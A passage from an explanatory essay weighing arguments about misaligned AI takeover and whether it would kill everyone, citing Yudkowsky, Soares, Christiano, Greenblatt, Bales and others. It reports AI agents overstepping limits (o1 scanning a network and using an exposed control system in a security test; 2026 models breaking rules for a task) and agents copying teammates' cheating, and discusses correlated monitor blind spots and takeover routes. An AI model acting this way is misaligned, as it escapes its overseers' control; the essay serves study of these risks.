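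Kraus doubts that a system only moderately smarter than people could invent such machines quickly. If nobody can make them, an AI system would have to rely on ordinary factories, which take years to build and are hard to hide. It could still take over, but people would have many more chances to stop it.

### Would other AI systems stop it?

Kraus says there could easily be billions of other highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025) that these agents could make an attack on humanity risky. People would fight back with the AI systems they still controlled, which might be useful even if they were less advanced. People might also ally with some independent systems against others. An AI system facing such opposition might do better to trade with people than to attack them.

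Yudkowsky and Soares expect all these systems, like AI monitors, to side with each other against people. That doesn't follow from misalignment alone, because two AI systems that both want the world's computing power have a reason to fight over it. They could divide it only if they trusted each other, though very capable systems might find ways to make promises that people can't.

Differences between the systems matter more than their number. Suppose ten AI monitors watch a powerful system, and each misses one dangerous plan in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will miss only one plan in 10 billion. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten will miss one plan in ten. A billion agents that run on three companies' models may therefore provide much less protection than a billion independent agents would. A monitor that behaves well alone may also behave badly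 in a group, as agents did in Vaid's experiments when they copied their teammates' cheating.

Rivals also have to be close enough in ability to put up real opposition. A five-year lead in technology would be a serious advantage in a war, but the weaker side can sometimes make up for it by spying or finding a cheap defense. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence. An AI system that pulled far ahead before anyone noticed would face much weaker opposition.

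### When a powerful AI system would disempower people

Bales also questions whether people must lose power when AI systems gain it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes rich while patients become healthier. Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. Instrumental convergence gives an AI system a reason to seek the power to do things, but people lose out only if the system also seeks power over them or takes things they need.

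An AI system might want to control people because their labor is useful or because they could interfere. It would have both the ability and a reason to do so only if its abilities fell in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weaker system couldn't control people, and a much stronger one would have little to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. If AI improves gradually, some system will probably pass through that zone. A system that skipped it could still harm people by taking their land and energy, even if it had no interest in controlling them.

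How far an AI system would go to acquire resources depends on whether its goal is open-ended. A system whose only goal is to give good advice about one stock trade in the next minute has little use for the world's resources. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have open-ended goals. He thinks the case that AI would radically disempower humans is fairly strong if Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumptions hold, but he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative. He is sceptical of an AI takeover but considers the matter unsettled.

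Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power. They also insist that each link between an accident and a permanent disaster needs its own evidence. For example, research on power cuts shows that failures can spread from one network to another, but it doesn't show that people could never recover.

They divide the risk of a permanent disaster into two parts:

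risk = P(catastrophe) × P(no lasting escape, given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe).

Sienicki and Sienicki use "permanent loss" to include extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and an irreversible loss of human influence over the future. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI causes a worldwide catastrophe and a 10% chance that such a catastrophe would be permanent. The chance of a permanent catastrophe is then 2%. If there is also a 3% chance that people gradually hand over control and can never get it back, the total risk is 5%, and most of it involves no battle. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own because they think the evidence can't support any yet.

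### What evidence would help

Nobody can test directly whether AI would defeat humanity, but Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring parts of the problem, such as how often people notice dangerous behavior in time and how often they then stop it. If people noticed 90% of takeover attempts in time and stopped 80% of those, 28% of attempts would not be stopped. To get this down to 1%, both rates would have to be about 99.5%. Results for today's agents may not hold for more capable ones, but poor results now would be a bad sign.

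People also need to know who is attacking them. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. Hugging Face also had to work out who was attacking it in July 2026. Governments could repeat such exercises to see whether they are getting faster at identifying the source.

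The argument about speed is easier to test, because companies already use AI to develop drugs, materials and machines. If AI designs more drugs but each one still takes years to test, physical limits are still slowing development. MIRI's comparison with space probes will look much stronger if new products start to need only a tenth as many experiments.

Researchers could also test whether AI agents from different companies report each other's misconduct when they would gain by joining in. Researchers could measure how much AI still depends on people by timing how long robots keep a data center or factory running without human help. A year without human repairs would be a warning, especially if the robots were making their own spare parts.

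## Would an AI indifferent to people kill everyone?

The fifth step of the extinction argument is that everyone would die once misaligned AI systems had taken over and could run their own factories and power stations without people. The systems would then have plenty of time to kill everyone, which RAND found would be very difficult, but they would still need a reason to do so, unless one of their projects killed people as a side effect.

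### Three routes from indifference to extinction

MIRI describes three ways an AI that gave human welfare no weight could kill everyone. It could use up the resources people need to survive, kill people because they might build a rival, or make the planet uninhabitable as a by-product of its industry.

People need air, water, food and sunlight, and an AI could put the same matter and energy to other uses. For example, Nate Soares recalls in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that burning everything alive on a square meter of the Earth's surface would release about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day, though he says he hadn't checked the figure in years. If it held everywhere, all living things would contain about ten days' worth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second, since nearly all of its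 light misses the Earth.

That makes living things look hardly worth burning for energy. Soares answers that an indifferent AI could take both them and the Sun, as long as it got more energy out of the living things than it used to collect them. It could also kill people indirectly, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a *Dyson sphere*), which would make the Earth freeze.

Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to prevent a rival by killing people than by watching them forever. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years, disagreed in the comments on the post. He said an AI civilization could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that this would take little energy compared with what a human body uses.

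Paul Christiano, who also replied to Soares, thinks the answer depends on how powerful the AI is. Killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, but a very powerful one could protect itself from people with a tiny part of its resources. The dangerous period would therefore come after an AI can do without human workers but before it is secure, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

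The damage to the planet could come from heat. Human civilization uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI's factories started out using as much power as we do and their use doubled every week, they would give off more heat than the absorbed sunlight after 13 weeks. The Earth would then have to radiate at least twice as much energy as it does now to stop warming. The energy an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling it requires a temperature about 19% higher. That would take the average surface temperature from 15°C to nearly 70°C.

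This fits MIRI's claim that the Earth could become uninhabitable within a few months, but it assumes the weekly doubling. The power would also have to come from something like nuclear fusion, because solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Christiano thinks pollution from rapid industrialization is a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere, and a more important one.

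### Where the line about atoms comes from

In his most famous sentence about AI, Yudkowsky wrote that it neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). MIRI's Korean translation dates the draft to August 2006.

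In the chapter, the sentence follows a story in which an AI works out how to design proteins and about a week later has microscopic machines that can rebuild things atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, so people would survive only if it chose an arrangement that included them.

The line is better read as a description of indifference. The chapter's claim is that an AI would rebuild everything it had no reason to leave alone. Quoted on its own, the line can sound as if an AI would want human bodies for raw material. But all humans together weigh around 400 million tons, or about one part in 15 trillion of the Earth, so no AI would need to hunt people down for that.

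### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano complained that Soares hadn't said how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of the resources it could eventually have.

Most of what the AI would lose by sparing people would come from delay. To keep the Earth livable, it would have to build more slowly at first, and Christiano thinks this would set it back by more like a month than a year. A delay matters to an AI that wants to spread through space, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. If the galaxies it could reach were lost at a steady rate over 10 billion years, a month's delay would lose it one part in 120 billion of them.

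Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Ruining the Earth and keeping people in a shelter would take less, and scanning their brains and running the copies on computers would take less still, and might need only a trillionth.

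Sunlight is easier to calculate. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometers at a distance of 150 million kilometers. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of that larger radius, so the share that hits the Earth is

π × 6,400² / (4π × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that collected the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for us.

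People could survive with a much smaller gap. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts, which is less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing crops takes far more sunlight than this, because they turn only a little of the light they receive into food, but there would still be plenty to spare.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting wild places, and on honoring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI could spare humanity by using a similarly small share of its resources, a very weak preference for keeping us alive could be enough for it to do so.

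### Why a small cost is not a reason to pay it

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would give up little by sparing the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman who had about $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's output corresponds to $77 of that fortune. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but he wouldn't give it to you just because you asked. An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth's sunlight would have slightly less energy for the things it cared about, and would get nothing in return.

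Readers of the essay objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. That is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't show that the argument Yudkowsky was criticizing is sound, because Arnault gives to causes he cares about. If he had divided the $100 million equally among everyone on Earth, each person would have received about a cent.

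Another reader said that people would only be asking to keep something they already had, not asking for a gift. Most humans would give weight to that distinction, but an AI would do so only if it cared about people or their property, so the distinction wouldn't protect people from a truly indifferent AI.

Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the claim that AI systems will leave us alone because the solar system is large. He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. As he says, whether the billionaire Bernard Arnault spends $77 on something depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and hardly at all on how rich he is. For the same reason, the essay can't show that an AI with even a slight wish to spare people would kill them.

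Yudkowsky also disputes the hope that AI systems will be easygoing and stop at a few billion watts. His evidence is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a mistake in the test setup. The model scanned the network, found a control system that someone had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed out the text. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep training for such persistence, and he thinks that if one company built a lazy superintelligence, another would build one that wasn't lazy.

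But the task in the o1 test had an end, and the model no longer needed the network once it had the text. An AI would need an open-ended goal to want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI with a hundred different wants would probably have at least one open-ended goal. This is plausible, but having so many wants also makes it more likely that one of them concerns people.

### Would a trace of concern be enough?

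Greenblatt agrees with Soares that AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of their industry. Soares says his post covers only true indifference, and that he needs a separate argument to show that an AI wouldn't care about us at all. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care about people even slightly, and whether that would save anybody.

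Soares thinks making an AI care "a tiny bit" about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. That concern would have to survive as the AI became far more capable and reconsidered what it wanted. An AI that now says it would rather not hurt anyone may have picked up a habit it will later drop.

Christiano thinks this is much too confident. Preferences seem to form in messy ways, and there are many ways to care slightly about the civilization that created you. He knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that would rule them all out. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would end up with no concern for people, but not 90%.

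Humans are some evidence for Christiano's view. Evolution didn't select us for kindness to weaker species, yet most of us care about them a little. But humans are only one example, and training an AI may not have the same result.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could care about us in the wrong way. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that people who love nature might still want to get rid of mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to edit them first. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations and don't expect any of them to happen.

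As in the example of the endlessly repeated day, people survive in several of these futures, even if only as digital copies. So part of the dispute is about what counts as survival. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to replace us with a version it likes better, and he counts that as killing us.

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised the harder problem that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. If a peach is worth $5 to you and an apple 5 cents, you won't spend 1% of your fruit budget on apples. Unless you want variety, you'll buy only peaches.

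The same could happen with galaxies. Suppose an AI can reach a billion of them and would have to give up one, a billionth of the total, to spare us. A galaxy like ours contains about 100 billion stars, so an AI that cared only about how many stars it could use, and valued humanity as much as a thousand of them, would let us die. Even if sparing us took only a trillionth of its resources, that would be 100 million stars.

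Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources even after learning how much that was. He also thinks an AI might not judge everything by how matter ends up arranged. Few people would kill a planet of aliens to gain a galaxy, because they think the aliens have a claim to be left alone.

This seems to be the most important point in the exchange. A goal that adds up value across the whole universe can outweigh a small preference for keeping people alive, but a rule against killing whoever is already there might hold no matter how many resources the AI gained. Today's models learn from human writing, which is full of such rules. But in the incidents of 2026, models broke rules that got in the way of a task.

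### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt's notes contain the most detailed attempt to answer this question with numbers, though he calls them low-effort and very speculative. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized practically all power, and counts an outcome as extinction if it kills everyone within 300 years. He also counts it as death if someone's mind is changed, without their consent, so thoroughly that they become a different person.

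He starts with deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. There is about a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, for any of these reasons:

- The AI might be impatient, so that waiting even a month cost it a lot.
- Several AI systems might be racing each other, so that whichever stopped to protect people fell behind.
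- It might simply never get around to such a minor priority, just as companies rarely do.

Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt raises this slightly because the motive might be strong, or the AI might not want to expand quickly. He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Many people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
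| An AI that wants to kill people or remake them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | A quarter of people, on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industry hasn't already killed everyone. He puts the overall chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That adds about 25 percentage points to the 25% from extinction, so on average about 50% of people die.

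The argument depends mostly on the 85% figure. Greenblatt reaches it partly because others, such as aliens an AI might one day meet, might reward the AI for sparing us. He also counts *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because they predict that the other will do the same. Soares has said that one version of this idea looks like "mumbojumbo" to him. One reader of the notes, who accepted the structure of the argument, put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, and most of that came from possible deals with aliens. Replacing 85% with 15% would make extinction far more likely than not.

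Greenblatt has changed his estimates several times. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that if it did, it would kill everyone, which makes the chance of extinction 33%. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%. After publishing the notes he became more pessimistic again, and raised the chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction, or something very like it, from 15% to about 25%, partly because he was unsure what should count. With his other figures unchanged, the total is again about a third.

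Christiano has also estimated about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thinks the most likely cause is a war between AI systems, in which moving a few days faster could decide the winner. He considers death from pure indifference possible, but less likely than death from such a war, from the takeover itself, or from an AI with some other preference that was bad for humans.

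John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, argued that either relatively few people would die or nearly everyone would. People would fight rather than let the oceans boil, and they would either win early or give the AI a reason to kill them all. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they collapse, and then deaths rise sharply. Levin compared this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

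Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone or leave only a few people alive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it will kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it will kill fewer than 1%. Unlike Greenblatt's, these figures include futures with no takeover. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die on average.

He is probably right that an AI able to kill half of humanity could often kill the rest. But a plane crash is over in seconds, while a takeover could last for years and go differently in different countries. Wars and plagues often kill a large share of a population and then stop. Greenblatt's average of 50% is also compatible with clustering, because an even chance of everyone dying or nobody dying has the same average.

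### Does the answer matter?

Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreement about these numbers should change what anyone does. If a takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would kill a quarter of humanity, the expected number of deaths is 400 million, about five times the toll of the Second World War. If it would kill 90%, the expected number is 1.4 billion. Either is a good reason to try very hard to prevent a takeover. Survivors would also permanently lose control of their future.

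Christiano takes the same view, and says the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Soares has a different reason for not dwelling on the question. He cares most about what humanity could do with the rest of the universe, and a takeover would prevent that even if some people survived in a small corner of it.

Shulman answered that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies. He argued that falsely telling them they will almost certainly die may frighten them into supporting something they otherwise wouldn't. He said climate activists similarly shouldn't claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Shulman was especially concerned that Soares hadn't examined a claim that was so useful to him.

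Soares denied he was misleading anyone. He admitted he hadn't thought about the question in great depth, but every plausible future he could see after a takeover involved what most people would call death. He also suspected that people would care more about the distant future if they thought about it longer.

Shulman's argument is stronger. Soares may sincerely expect everyone to die, but an argument that covers only indifferent AI isn't enough to support a warning of near-certain death. "AI could take over, and many or all of us could die" would be alarming enough, and Christiano and Greenblatt could both agree with it.

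The numbers could also affect some policies. Greenblatt mentions that some measures, such as defenses against engineered pandemics, might reduce deaths without preventing a takeover in the long run. These measures are worth more if people could survive a takeover. The choice is harder when preventing a takeover is itself dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares would bomb a rogue data center even under threat of nuclear war, and someone who expects a takeover to kill everyone has a much stronger reason to accept that risk than someone who expects most people to survive.
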